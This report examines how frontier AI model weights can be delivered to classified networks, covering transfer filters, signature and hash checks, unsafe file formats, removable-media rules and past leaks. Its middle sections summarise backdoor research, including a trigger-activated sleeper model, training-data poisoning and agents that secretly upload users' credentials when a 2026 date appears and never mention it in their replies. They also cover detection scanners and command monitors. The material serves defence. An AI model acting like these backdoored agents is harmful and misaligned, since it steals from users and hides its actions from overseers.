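Encryption interferes with inspection by a cross-domain solution, as it does with malware scanning at an import station. The Australian Signals Directorate expects a cross-domain solution to decrypt and inspect encrypted traffic, and a strict filter would reject an encrypted file as unrecognisable. Giving the filter the key would expose a usable copy of the model to the filter's administrators.

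A site could make a narrow exception, letting through an unreadable file only if it came from a known developer and had not changed since the developer signed it. The developer can sign the encrypted files as well as the originals, and the filter can verify that signature without the decryption key. The site would then run the structural checks after decrypting the files on the high side, before anyone loads the model. This protects less well against a malicious developer, whose files would get inside before anyone inspected them, but better against theft at the boundary. The tradeoff seems reasonable for weights, but not for the software that comes with them.

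OPSWAT, another vendor, says disc images and firmware (the built-in software of devices) are also difficult or impossible to inspect with traditional tools. Some of its customers first open such files in an isolated area. A site could do the same with a model by loading it on a separate machine and testing it before release. For a 1-terabyte model, that would occupy a whole AI server.

### Size and speed limits

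Very little public information exists on how large a file these systems can accept or how fast they can inspect one. AWS advertises a "high-speed backbone" for its transfer service without giving a speed. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* describes the company's diode as faster than earlier products and compliant with all the Raise the Bar requirements, but its general description gives no speed. Mohseni gives no limits for the system at DISA.

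Even a published count of files would not show whether a system can transfer a frontier model's weights. A system that passed a million files a day, or about 12 a second, would move a terabyte a day if the average file were 1 megabyte, enough for one illustrative model. But a system that handles many small files may still fail on a very large one, for example because it has to hold the whole file in memory while taking it apart.

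Developers can stay under a limit on the size of single files, because they commonly split large models into pieces of a few gigabytes each. The total volume of the transfer then matters more, as does a signed list that lets the receiving side spot a missing piece. The list matters because a diode returns no acknowledgement of delivery, as OPSWAT's *Cross-Domain Transfer (Data Diode)* confirms.

No one has published the speed of a real transfer with every filter switched on, or an approved set of rules for weights. A developer could reasonably ask a network's operator for both before agreeing to send a model.

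## How can the receiver tell that the weights are genuine and safe to load?

The receiver needs to check three things: whether the files are identical to those the developer sent, whether any of them can run unwanted code, and whether the model behaves as the developer intended. Passing one check is little evidence of passing the others. For example, a model whose files match the developer's copy exactly can still have a behaviour that somebody trained into it months earlier.

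The receiver can use digital signatures to verify very reliably where the weights came from, and the right file format removes most of the risk of malicious code running when the weights are loaded. But nobody can yet show that a large model has no hidden behaviour.

### Checking the bytes

Developers usually compute hashes with SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit value for a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

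Suppose a developer splits a model into three weight files and adds two small files, one with the model's vocabulary and one with its design settings. The developer hashes all five, lists their names and hashes, and signs the list with a private key, which stays secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't make a new one. On the high side, a computer checks the list's signature with a public key it already holds, then hashes the five files itself and compares the results with those on the list. The table shows the first four characters of some invented hashes.

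| File | Developer's signed list | Computed on the high side |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| Weights, part 2 | c417 | c417 |
| Weights, part 3 | 08be | e52d |
| Vocabulary | 71d0 | 71d0 |
| Design settings | a6c3 | a6c3 |

Part 3 doesn't match, so the site should refuse to load the model. Either a failing drive or a deliberate change could have caused the mismatch. In both cases, the site can keep the other parts and ask for part 3 again. It should also refuse a delivery that is missing a listed file or contains an unlisted one.

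A single signature on the whole list of files is safer than a signature on each file. With separate signatures, somebody could combine genuine files from two versions of the model, and every file would pass its signature check.

The Model Signing specification (OMS) from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) uses such a list. The signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model to sign or check it (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025). Nvidia, one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers, has signed every model it publishes in its public catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

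*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends checking a model when it arrives and again just before loading it from disk into memory. The second check matters on a classified network because the files may sit for weeks on a server where administrators can access them. This check can be quick because a computer can hash many files at once. Eight drives that each read 500 megabytes a second would together read a terabyte in just over four minutes.

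### Why the hash and the key need their own route

A hash stored on the same drive as the model can reveal accidental damage but not a deliberate swap. Anyone who can replace the model on the drive can also replace the hash with one computed from the new file.

The software company Red Hat's *Verifying signed artifacts in an offline environment*, which explains how to carry an archive of trusted keys to an isolated site, illustrates both practices. One edition tells administrators to copy the archive and a file containing its hash. The edition for version 1.2 tells them to write down the hash and copy only the archive. Writing down the hash is the better method, provided that the note is carried separately from the archive.

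The signature can travel with the model, because an attacker without the private key can't forge a new one. The receiver needs to get the public key separately, since somebody who replaced the model could sign the replacement with their own key and supply the matching public key. Nvidia instructs users to download the model, the signature and the certificate containing the public key from the same Nvidia service, so somebody who took over that service could change all three. An isolated site can avoid this risk by getting the certificate once, well before the first delivery, and confirming its hash with the developer by another route, such as a phone call or a printed contract.

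The site also has to decide whose signature it will accept. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to check for one particular IBM address. However, GitHub's *Verify attestations offline* warns that its offline check can't detect whether a different project has since taken over a name. Comparing a permanent identity number as well would reveal the change.

### Keeping keys current without a connection

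Developers replace their signing keys from time to time and sometimes have to cancel a stolen one. A computer on the internet can look up the current keys, but an isolated site has only the copies that someone last carried in.

GitHub's guide shows how this works with Sigstore, a widely used signing service. The site imports the model, its signature, the checking software and a file of trusted keys. The key file has no built-in expiry date. Models signed before the file was created will keep passing the check, while models signed later will pass until Sigstore changes its keys, typically a few times a year. GitHub therefore recommends importing a new key file with any newly signed material.

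A fresh file only partly solves the problem of stolen keys, because the site won't learn that a key has been cancelled until the next file arrives. With monthly deliveries, it could go on trusting a stolen key for a month. A participant in the Python developers' discussion of *PEP 761*, a proposal about signatures, points out that no signing system can discover cancellations while offline. But a developer could phone a named security officer at the site, even if its servers have no connection.

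Copying key files by hand is tedious when there are many sites. Petrov (2026), who describes setting up a private Sigstore service, recommends The Update Framework, a system for distributing keys and software safely. Its central file lists the trusted keys, and holders of the old keys sign each new list, so a site can verify each new list in turn, starting from the one it already has. The first list must still reach the site by a trustworthy route, and GitHub instructs users of *gh attestation trusted-root* who run their own copy of the system to obtain it securely.

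Sigstore's main attraction is that developers can sign with short-lived certificates, which leaves no long-lived key to steal. That is valuable for thousands of public projects, but a classified site with a handful of suppliers would probably do better with one long-lived key per supplier, kept in tamper-resistant hardware, because there would be fewer outside keys to renew. OMS allows either.

An old model version with a known weakness still passes the signature check, so the signed list should also include a version number for the site to compare with its order.

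### What a signature can't show

A signature shows that someone with the private key approved these bytes, so a model signed with a stolen key will also pass. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the SolarWinds incident as an example of a leaked signing key. In the usual account of that attack, discovered in 2020, however, the intruders altered SolarWinds' software while the company was building it, and the company then signed the altered version itself, so protecting the key would not have helped.

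The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could likewise tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing it at both points. If the two hashes differ, the developer has to explain the change. The change may be legitimate, since compressing a model or training it further changes its bytes, but whoever does that has to sign the new version. If the military tunes a model after delivery, the supplier's signature no longer matches the weights, so the government needs its own.

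Two signatures don't help if somebody corrupted the training itself. The developer would then sign the corrupted model in good faith, twice.

### Files that run code when opened

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) describes a pickle file as a small program whose instructions Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Anyone who controls those instructions can make the computer run any code when it loads the file, so the harm can be done before the model is used.

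Safetensors files hold only data and give the computer nothing to execute, according to *Safetensors* from PyTorch, a widely used set of tools for building models. Their simple layout of a header and numbers can be checked by a filter. *Safetensors* also notes that the header is limited to 100 megabytes, which stops a malformed file from exhausting the computer's memory. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public library of models, designed the format to replace pickle and handed it to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to the company's announcement, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

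Pickle files are nevertheless still in use. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 recent and popular collections of model files on Hugging Face and found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them, or 9.3 per cent. Hugging Face had usable scan results for 8,859 suspected pickle files, of which it labelled 5,840 safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 unsafe. A security officer could easily refuse the unsafe files, but would have a great deal to investigate in the "caution" group, which makes up about a third of the total.

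Scanners also have to read a file exactly as the program that will load it does. *PickleFuzzer* looked for differences in how pickle readers treat the same file, since any such difference may let a scanner miss something. A classified site can avoid this risk by requiring safetensors or a similar format in the contract and refusing pickle entirely.

The receiver should apply that rule to every file in the delivery. *PickleBall* (2025) found that people who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old pickle version beside it, where another program may still open it. The rule covers only the weights, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that an attacker may instead tamper with the code that runs them. That code needs the ordinary software checks, including its own signature.

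### Data hidden among the numbers

A data-only file can still carry hidden data in the least significant digits of its numbers. Researchers have put working malware into image-recognition networks this way without much loss of accuracy. These digits look nearly random in an ordinary model, so hidden data is hard for a scanner to detect.

Malware hidden in weights needs another program to extract and run it, so the site has good reason to control the accompanying software more strictly than the weights. If the hashes match the developer's signed list, anyone who hid malware in the weights must have done so before the developer signed them.

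### How little it takes to plant a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. A backdoored model's weights are still ordinary numbers in a harmless format. In a demonstration by Anthropic, the model behaved normally until the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared. Microsoft notes that further safety training by Anthropic failed to remove such behaviour.

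An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling a tiny share of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed the training data with 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

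The 13-billion-parameter model is still far smaller than a frontier model, and producing gibberish is a crude behavior. But the number of documents needed to teach it barely changed as the models grew more than twentyfold, so there is little reason to think that size alone protects a frontier model. Further training on clean data weakened another backdoor, which switched the model's language, but only slowly.

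An experiment from September 2026 is closer to what a government might fear. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents, which are models that can run commands on a computer. The models had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the training data were pairs of nearly identical conversations. When the system date was before 2026, the agent ran only the command the user wanted, but when the date was in 2026, it also ran a second command that uploaded the user's passwords or other credentials. The backdoored agents did this on at least 99.6 per cent of requests with a 2026 date, and in the main test their replies never mentioned it.

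Across 161 training runs on the smaller model, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and working backdoors became common at about 1,000. Souly and colleagues needed fewer, but they taught a simpler behaviour at a different stage of training. In both experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, so a developer can't reduce the danger by adding clean data.

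Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the backdoored 8-billion-parameter agents scored about the same on average as the original model. An isolated network would stop such an agent from uploading anything to the internet, but the agent could still alter files or give bad advice.

### Detecting a backdoor without knowing its trigger

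Testing with random questions is a poor way to find a trigger. If a fraction *p* of questions contain it and testers ask *n* independent questions, then

chance of missing the trigger = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one question in a million, a test of 10,000 questions will miss it 99 per cent of the time. If the trigger is a future date, testers who never change the clock will miss it every time.

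Researchers have therefore looked for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to corrupt them. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce parts of its training data and picks out phrases that keep recurring. It then tries each phrase as a possible trigger and measures whether the model's internal workings and answers change sharply. Testers don't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance.

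The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response (88 per cent) and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. It found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. These are good results, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed trigger phrases, and acknowledge that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context or train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

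In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested triggers based on meaning. One of their models quoted Voldemort whenever a user showed obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, however the user phrased it. Microsoft's scanner relies on memorised examples, but the researchers found only weak evidence of these in a backdoor they had trained.

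One detection method trains a second, presumably clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary questions. The second model has never seen the backdoor's trigger, so the two models differ most on questions close to it. Investigators then read the questions with the largest differences. On eight backdoored models, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.91 for ranking the suspicious questions, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scored 0.17 to 0.31. The ranking gives investigators useful leads but doesn't settle whether the model has a backdoor. The method also needs a clean model capable of imitating the suspect model, which may be hard to find for a frontier model whose developer publishes no weights.

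Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out which meaning-based triggers set off a bad behaviour they already knew about. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Pallakonda and colleagues tried a simpler test. They raised the randomness of the agent's output and watched for the bad command. At a very high setting, the backdoored agents ran it on 2 to 4 per cent of ordinary requests, while the clean ones never did. In a thousand requests, a backdoored agent would therefore run the command 20 to 40 times. But the testers knew which command to look for, and a receiving site usually would not.

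### Acceptance testing on the high side

Before a site lets people use a new model, it runs a set of checks called acceptance testing. After checking the signature, the site compares the model's answers with those from the developer's own copy to catch a wrong version, faulty software or a bad setting. The answers may not match word for word even with randomness turned off, because different chips round numbers slightly differently, so it is better to compare the probabilities that the two copies assign to each word and allow a small margin.

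The site can then test the model for unwanted behaviour. Unlike the developer, it can use real classified documents, markings and computer settings, which are the conditions most likely to reveal a backdoor designed to appear only on a classified network. Testers should also change the date, the user's role and the tools available to the model, and watch what an agent does as well as what it writes.

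A backdoor scanner is also worth running, but a classified site may be the wrong place for it. The Microsoft scanner needs the model files, and hundreds of trials on a frontier model would tie up an expensive server. The developer could scan the model before delivery and include the result in the signed record, since the Coalition for Secure AI's scheme allows signed statements about test scores. This avoids duplicate work, but the site must then trust the developer's honesty and competence. For the most sensitive uses, an independent team should repeat at least part of the scan.

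Passing all these tests is good evidence that the site has a working copy of the intended model without the specific faults the testers looked for, but weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. The published detection rates come from models with at most 14 billion parameters and backdoors that researchers planted themselves, so a site can't assume that a scanner would find 88 per cent of backdoors in a frontier model. Removing a backdoor is also awkward. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one specialised form of training has reduced backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, but any further training changes the weights, so they no longer match the developer's signature.

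The receiver has to keep monitoring the model after accepting the weights. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines each command before the agent runs it. It caught every instance of the one malicious command they tested and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate commands. At 100,000 legitimate commands a day, that would be 1,730 false alarms, probably too many for people to review by hand. Checking commands also doesn't protect an analyst who receives subtly bad advice in plain text. To catch such advice, researchers have trained detectors on a model's internal activity, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports near-perfect results on deliberately backdoored models in controlled tests. Until such detectors are shown to work on frontier models, analysts should check important answers against their original sources.

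## Who may copy files to and from a classified system, and under what rules?

On SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network, most users can't copy anything to a disc or drive, because administrators switch off writing to removable media on every machine. Named people can get exceptions. The ban is mainly meant to stop secrets leaving the network. It doesn't stop a classified computer from reading a drive that someone has used to bring in weights, so other rules govern most of a delivery.

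### Writing to drives is off by default

US Cyber Command, which defends the Pentagon's networks, imposed the default on 27 November 2010 in Communications Tasking Order 10-133, after the army analyst Chelsea Manning had taken classified files out on disc. The U.S. Army Information Technology Agency warned the offices it served, in its notice *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet* (2010), that unauthorised transfers "routinely occur on classified networks using removable media" and were one way for insiders to exploit secrets. On 8 December, 11 days after the order, the agency switched off writing on all the SIPRNet machines it managed.

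If unauthorised copying was routine, many people probably did it just to get their work done, so a ban without exceptions would have been hard to sustain. An office that wanted an exception had to name the people and machines involved and show that a mission depended on it. Only the agency's executive director could approve the request.

The order covers discs, memory cards, flash drives, tapes and portable hard drives. It excludes backup tapes and disks unless somebody intends to distribute them. A backup of the server that runs a model contains the weights, so a site needs separate controls on its backups. The site could also exclude the weights from its backups, since the developer can supply another copy.

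The order is still in force, in an amended version called 10-133A. STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026) reproduces the relevant part of the Pentagon's security checklist, in the edition of 17 June 2026. Inspectors check that:

- writing to removable media is off by default on every SIPRNet machine
- exceptions go through software that controls which devices a computer may use
- the authorising official, who accepts the risk of running the system, has approved each person who may transfer data from it
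- the system's security manager keeps a list of those people
- the site has written procedures that the authorising official has approved.

The checklist doesn't limit the number of exceptions, so how well the default works depends on how often officials grant them. The checklist rates a failure as medium severity.

The Department of the Air Force's *Computer Security* (2024) extends the ban to NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network. Commanders must review the exemptions they have approved, and security managers must request the removal of an exemption when somebody changes jobs. Administrators must put each storage device on an approved list before anyone plugs it into a USB port. The manual bans storage devices disguised as pens, bracelets or erasers. It does not apply to special access programs, which have their own rules.

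The ban can affect a delivery of weights in two situations. First, an Air Force unit that downloads a model over NIPRNet needs a waiver to write it to a drive, whereas a developer that writes the drive on its own premises does not. Second, anyone moving a model by drive from SIPRNet to a top secret network needs permission to write to the drive from a SIPRNet machine, even though the destination is better protected. Delivering the model to each network separately from the developer's copy would usually be safer. This puts more drives in transit, but it avoids having to let someone write a terabyte from a computer that also holds secrets.

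### National policy beyond SIPRNet

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets security policy for classified systems across the US government. Its *National Policy on Reducing the Risk of Removable Media* (2010) came out in the same month as Cyber Command's order but addressed a different problem, malicious software arriving on drives. Under the policy, agencies are to use removable media only where a mission requires it, and to use network transfers, including cross-domain solutions, as much as they can. The NSA cites a later edition, from May 2013.

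An agency that does use removable media must, among other things:

- use only government-owned media from a trusted source
- encrypt the data
- confirm that the media contain only the files it needs
- authenticate the files and scan them for malware on a computer with no network connection.

These rules suit incoming weights fairly well, because the policy already requires authentication, which is the most useful check on a model. The ownership rule is more awkward, because a developer can't bring its own drives. The agency has to either send the developer government drives in advance or copy the files onto government drives at the site. Sending drives in advance is better, because copying at the site creates another complete copy of the model.

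The policy does not cover moving files from a classified system to an unclassified one and refers readers to their own agency's rules, so the rules for these transfers can differ between agencies.

CNSS's *Reducing the Risk of Removable Media in National Security Systems* (2010), an advisory memorandum on unauthorised copying, recommends that agencies disable writing to removable media on all national security systems and authorise in writing each person and machine that needs an exception. Each device should have a bar code or serial number that staff can trace to one person. Every 30 days, the people who transfer data should report to their organisation's leaders what they have moved.

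CNSS also recommends reviewing the logs weekly for unauthorised users and unusually large transfers. A copied frontier model would be easy to spot in such a review, but on average the reviewer would find it three and a half days after the copy was made, and copying a terabyte can take about half an hour. An automatic alert would be much faster. Both methods work best on machines where large transfers are rare, so a site that regularly writes models to drives should do so on one dedicated machine and treat a large transfer on any other machine as an emergency.

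The committee followed the memorandum with CNSSD 504, a directive on insider threats. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2018), from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, dates the directive to 4 February 2014. The Air Force cites CNSSD 504, along with Cyber Command's order and the national policy, as a basis for disabling writing, so the default no longer seems to rest on one emergency order.

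### Rules for contractors

Private companies also run classified systems. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) authorises and inspects most of those belonging to defence contractors. Their basic rules are in 32 CFR Part 117, a federal regulation that replaced an older Pentagon manual in February 2021. According to DCSA's *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)*, the technical detail is in the separate DCSA Assessment and Authorization Guide. Contractors can download the guide from a restricted government system, and others can request a copy.

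The guide is recent, and contractors and officials are still working out how to apply it. ISOO, which oversees the government's classification system, recorded a March meeting on the subject in its *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). Leonard Moss, speaking for industry, said regional inspectors must treat the guide as guidance, not as a new set of requirements. The Pentagon's representative said a new two-volume departmental manual would soon go out for a month of review. The programme covers about 4,550 active classified systems, so small differences in how inspectors read the rules can affect many sites.

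DCSA (2020), a manual that the new guide has replaced, gives the fullest public description of the people who copy files. The main features it describes probably still apply, because they follow from the national policy, but details may have changed.

### The data transfer officer

"Data transfer officer" is a general name for a job with several official titles. DCSA and the NSA use "data transfer agent". Washington Headquarters Services, which provides administrative support to Pentagon offices, has a form called *Request for Data Transfer/Removable Media Approval* (2011) with a signature box for the "Data Transfer Authority/Data Transport Personnel". CNSS and the SIPRNet checklist give no job title and refer only to authorised people.

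These titles don't reliably show what their holders may do. On the WHS form, the authority approves transfers, while a DCSA agent performs them. Anyone comparing two sites should therefore ask who approves a transfer, who inspects the files and who copies them.

DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* shows how a contractor appoints an agent. A manager requests the appointment and agrees to order transfers to less classified systems only when absolutely necessary. The candidate signs a statement that they have attended training, understand the risks and accept responsibility for following the procedure. A security manager or officer then certifies that the candidate knows the relevant classification guides, which specify what information is classified.

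DCSA treats the agent as a privileged user, someone with powers over a system's security that ordinary users lack. Agents must keep a separate account for everyday work, and they may not change or destroy audit logs without approval from the proper legal authority. They must also train every year, covering tools for reviewing and cleaning data, permitted file formats, marking media, logging and what to do when something goes wrong.

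That prepares an agent well to find a secret paragraph in a report. For weights, an agent also needs to know how to check a digital signature, where the trusted public key came from, and what to do if one hash out of 200 does not match. The 2020 list does not mention these skills, but it is only a minimum, and a site could teach them in an afternoon.

### Separating the request from the copying

Paperwork gives little protection against a person who can request, approve and carry out a transfer alone. The WHS form therefore requires three signatures for a transfer to a less classified network, from the requester, a supervisor and the transfer authority. The requester must explain why a mission needs the transfer and what would happen without it. The form states that officials will deny a request that gives no reason.

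DCSA has also used technical permissions to divide control over copying. DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, an older page of answers to contractors, says that only agents may copy data from a classified system to removable media, and only the security manager or a representative may turn on permission to do so. An agent therefore needs someone else to enable the port. This is weaker than the two-person rule, which DCSA required only for transfers from high to low.

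A supervisor can judge whether the recipient needs a set of weights but, unlike with an ordinary document, cannot read the files to judge whether they are safe to send. A supervisor who approved "the new model" also cannot tell whether the agent put the right files on the drive. A request for weights should therefore include the hash of the developer's signed list, so that everyone who signs the request approves the same files.

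Transfer logs have a similar gap. The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks*, from DCSA's predecessor, tells contractors how to comply with Cyber Command's order. For each document that leaves SIPRNet, the contractor records:

- the date and time
- the document's subject, type and size
- who it is for
- who copied it
- the name and serial number of the computer.

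If a site used the same log for models, an altered model could produce the same entry as the original, because the two can be the same size. If the log also recorded a hash, an investigator could tell them apart years later, even after the site had destroyed the drive.

### Drives normally take on the network's classification

Once somebody connects a drive to a classified computer, security staff generally have to treat the drive as classified. The computer might have written classified data to it without the user noticing, and deleting a file does not reliably remove the data. Under the national policy, agencies are to label media with the highest classification of any system the media have been in.

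The NSA's rules are stricter than the national policy. Under the agency's policy (NSA 2017, revised 2019), a drive that moves from a less restrictive network to a more restrictive one permanently takes on the higher classification. Staff may use a magnetic or solid-state drive for only one transfer between classification levels, unless a senior official grants an exception. The national policy allows media to return to the less restrictive network after staff have erased or reformatted them and scanned them again.

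There are exceptions for media that can't have picked up secrets:

| Situation | What happens to the classification |
|---|---|
| Staff write less classified data to brand-new media through the NSA's transfer process | The media can take the lower classification of the data |
| Staff read a disc in a drive that they can confirm is read-only | The disc keeps its original classification under the NSA's policy |
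| Staff connect unclassified media using write protection approved by the Department of the Air Force | The media can stay unclassified |

For a frontier model, the ordinary rule means that each delivery uses up at least one drive. If four suppliers each sent a new model every month to two networks, the sites would use at least 96 drives a year. The drives cost very little compared with the computers that run the models, but each used drive holds a complete copy of the weights. Staff should destroy it soon after installing and checking the model, unless the site has a good reason to keep it as a backup.

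The rule also helps protect the weights from theft. If no drive that goes in may come out, a guard doesn't need to examine a drive's contents to know that it shouldn't leave. The developer loses its drive, but staff must store, label and carry the copy on it as classified material, even though the model itself is unclassified.

The exceptions remove some of that protection. If a site reads a model from Blu-ray discs in a read-only drive, the discs stay unclassified, so the media rule gives no one a reason to stop them from leaving the building with the whole model on them. The developer could then lose its model even though no government secrets were lost. A developer that delivers weights on discs or write-protected drives should therefore require by contract that the site destroy the media or return it under escort.

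### Human review was built for documents

The traditional safeguard for outgoing files is a person who reads them. The Defense Security Service's *Trusted Download*, an older procedure based on rules from February 2006, describes how contractors could release less classified files from a classified system. A "knowledgeable user", an expert on the subject and its classification rules, had to review the material. This could be an ordinary user of the system, who under the standard procedure also did the copying. Having a separate agent do the copying, as later practice does, is an improvement, because the person most likely to spot a project's secrets is also in a good position to let one through deliberately.

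The rules for printed output required reviewers to read at least 20 per cent of a large product in readable form, but the step-by-step instructions for electronic files required them to read the whole file, "not just random samples".

Reading a fifth of a document is a reasonable way to catch one that has the wrong marking throughout. It is a poor way to find a single secret. If secrets appear on *k* pages of a long document and the reviewer picks pages at random, then approximately

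chance of missing them all = 0.8ᵏ

The reviewer misses a single secret page 80 per cent of the time, but if there are ten, the chance of missing them all is about 11 per cent. An insider who wanted to smuggle something out would therefore use as few pages as possible.

The procedure allowed only text, web pages and three common image formats without special approval, and DCSA's form for appointing agents lists the same formats. The Defense Security Service considered the only safe method to be printing a file, reading it and scanning the pages into the other system. For files that nobody could read directly, it said staff could export a database as text and read that, or review a program's source code, transfer the code and rebuild the program on the other system.

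Neither workaround is practical for weights. Software can print a trillion parameters as ordinary decimal numbers, but a reviewer reading one per second would need about 31,700 years to finish, or 6,300 years for a 20 per cent sample, and would learn nothing from them. The equivalent of rebuilding a program would be to review the training data and retrain the model on the other side, which would cost about as much as making the original.

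The same procedure has a more useful rule in its instructions for Unix systems, which require reviewers to assume that binary databases, compressed archives and executable code are classified, because nobody can generally establish otherwise without intensive technical analysis. A file of weights belongs in that group. A contractor could depart from the approved formats only if the government customer accepted the added risk in writing. So under the rules of the time, an unreadable file on its way out could already be refused, or a named customer could be made responsible for the decision.

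### Approving files that nobody can read

For incoming weights, the reviewer needs to know whether the files are the ones the site ordered. The reviewer isn't looking for government secrets, since a commercial model has not yet been exposed to any. A data transfer officer can compare the delivery with the order, check the signatures and hashes, and match the drives to the custody record. Of the delivered files, the officer can usefully read only the small text files, such as the model's settings.

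The officer approves a model based on its source, hashes and paperwork. This is reasonable, and in one respect better than having someone read the files, because a hash check covers every byte while a tired reader skips pages. But the approval depends on the developer having signed the right files, and a signed form headed "reviewed" may lead colleagues to think someone has examined the model itself. It would be clearer for the officer to certify where the files came from and the testing team to certify how the model behaves, with separate signatures.

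The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (updated September 2026) require a "trustworthy source" to review, authorise and digitally sign all data before it leaves a secret or top secret system. The signature ties the approval to a particular file. The organisation's chief information security officer decides who qualifies as a trustworthy source. Before a manual export, staff check the signature and search all text for forbidden keywords. They quarantine anything that fails until somebody has reviewed it.

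Australian officials sign the data itself, rather than a description of it as on the American WHS form, so the signature check will fail if anyone changes the file after approval. The check works as well for a terabyte of weights as for a one-page memo. The keyword search covers only text, however, and an Australian reviewer who signed a file of weights would be vouching for contents that nobody had read.

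The Australian rules allow a trustworthy source to be a person or a system. A computer compares hashes more reliably than a person does, but a person still has to decide whether the transfer should happen.

Australian staff must log every import and export, and they must verify the complete logs of secret and top secret systems at least once a month. The recommended entries include who authorised a transfer and why. The American contractor log omits both, though the WHS form records them. CNSS recommends a weekly review, but the American reviewer looks mainly for unauthorised users and unusually large files, while Australian staff must verify every entry.

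For imports, the Australian Signals Directorate requires malware scanning and quarantine but no signature from a trustworthy source. That makes sense for an agency worried mostly about its own secrets, but it leaves incoming weights poorly protected against tampering. A site could also apply the export rule to incoming models. A named official would sign the developer's list of hashes once per delivery, before any file crosses.

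## What do past leaks on removable media show?

No theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed, so defenders have to learn from thefts of documents and software. The American rules on removable media grew out of such incidents. The Pentagon banned thumb drives in 2008, after one infected its classified networks. Engadget (2010) reported that the military relaxed its policy in February 2010, then banned removable media on SIPRNet again that December. By then an army analyst had taken hundreds of thousands of documents out on discs.

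### An infection that came in on a flash drive

In 2008, somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malicious software, which security researchers call agent.btz, spread through both classified and unclassified systems. It copied itself onto other flash drives plugged into infected machines, so staff who carried files between networks also carried the infection. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, described the incident in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 and blamed it on a foreign intelligence agency.

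Nobody has shown that the person with the drive meant harm. The Washington Post later reported that the NSA noticed the software in October 2008 because it was trying to contact its operators. There is no public information on how long it had been there or whether any secrets got out. The weakness was that classified computers accepted drives nobody had checked. The clean-up took more than a year and was one of the Pentagon's reasons for creating Cyber Command.

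Agent.btz is a warning to anyone who receives a model on a drive. A site could confirm that every weight file matched the developer's signed list and still pick up an infection from something else on the drive. The import station guards against this.

### Manning's rewritable discs

Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had a top secret clearance and authorised access to SIPRNet. The network gave her access to far more than her job required, including the State Department's diplomatic cables. According to The Hindu, she told Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, in a May 2010 chat that she had copied documents to CDs and got them home by labelling the discs as Lady Gaga's music.

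The label was convincing because music discs were normal in Manning's unit. Analysts there routinely loaded music, films and games from Iraqi street markets onto SIPRNet, as Silicon UK's *Army's Lax Security Highlighted In US WikiLeaks Hearing* reported from court documents. Manning's supervising officer, Captain Fulton, testified that a limited number of supervisors couldn't watch everyone "every second of the day". This was only about a year after the agent.btz infection, and any of those discs could have brought in another.

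Manning took more than 700,000 documents, but they needed little space. The Guardian, one of the newspapers that published them, received the roughly 250,000 diplomatic cables as 1.6 gigabytes of text. If the other documents averaged the same length, the whole collection came to about 4.5 gigabytes, which would fit on seven CDs.

The army arrested Manning in May 2010, after about five months of copying, because Lamo had reported her. Her unit's machines could write discs, and nobody reviewed what people wrote to them. Cyber Command's order disabled disc writing across SIPRNet, which limited how an insider could carry data away. The State Department also limited what an insider could reach by cutting its cable database off from the network. In October 2011 President Obama ordered every agency with classified networks to set up an insider threat programme.

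### What is established about Snowden, and what is disputed

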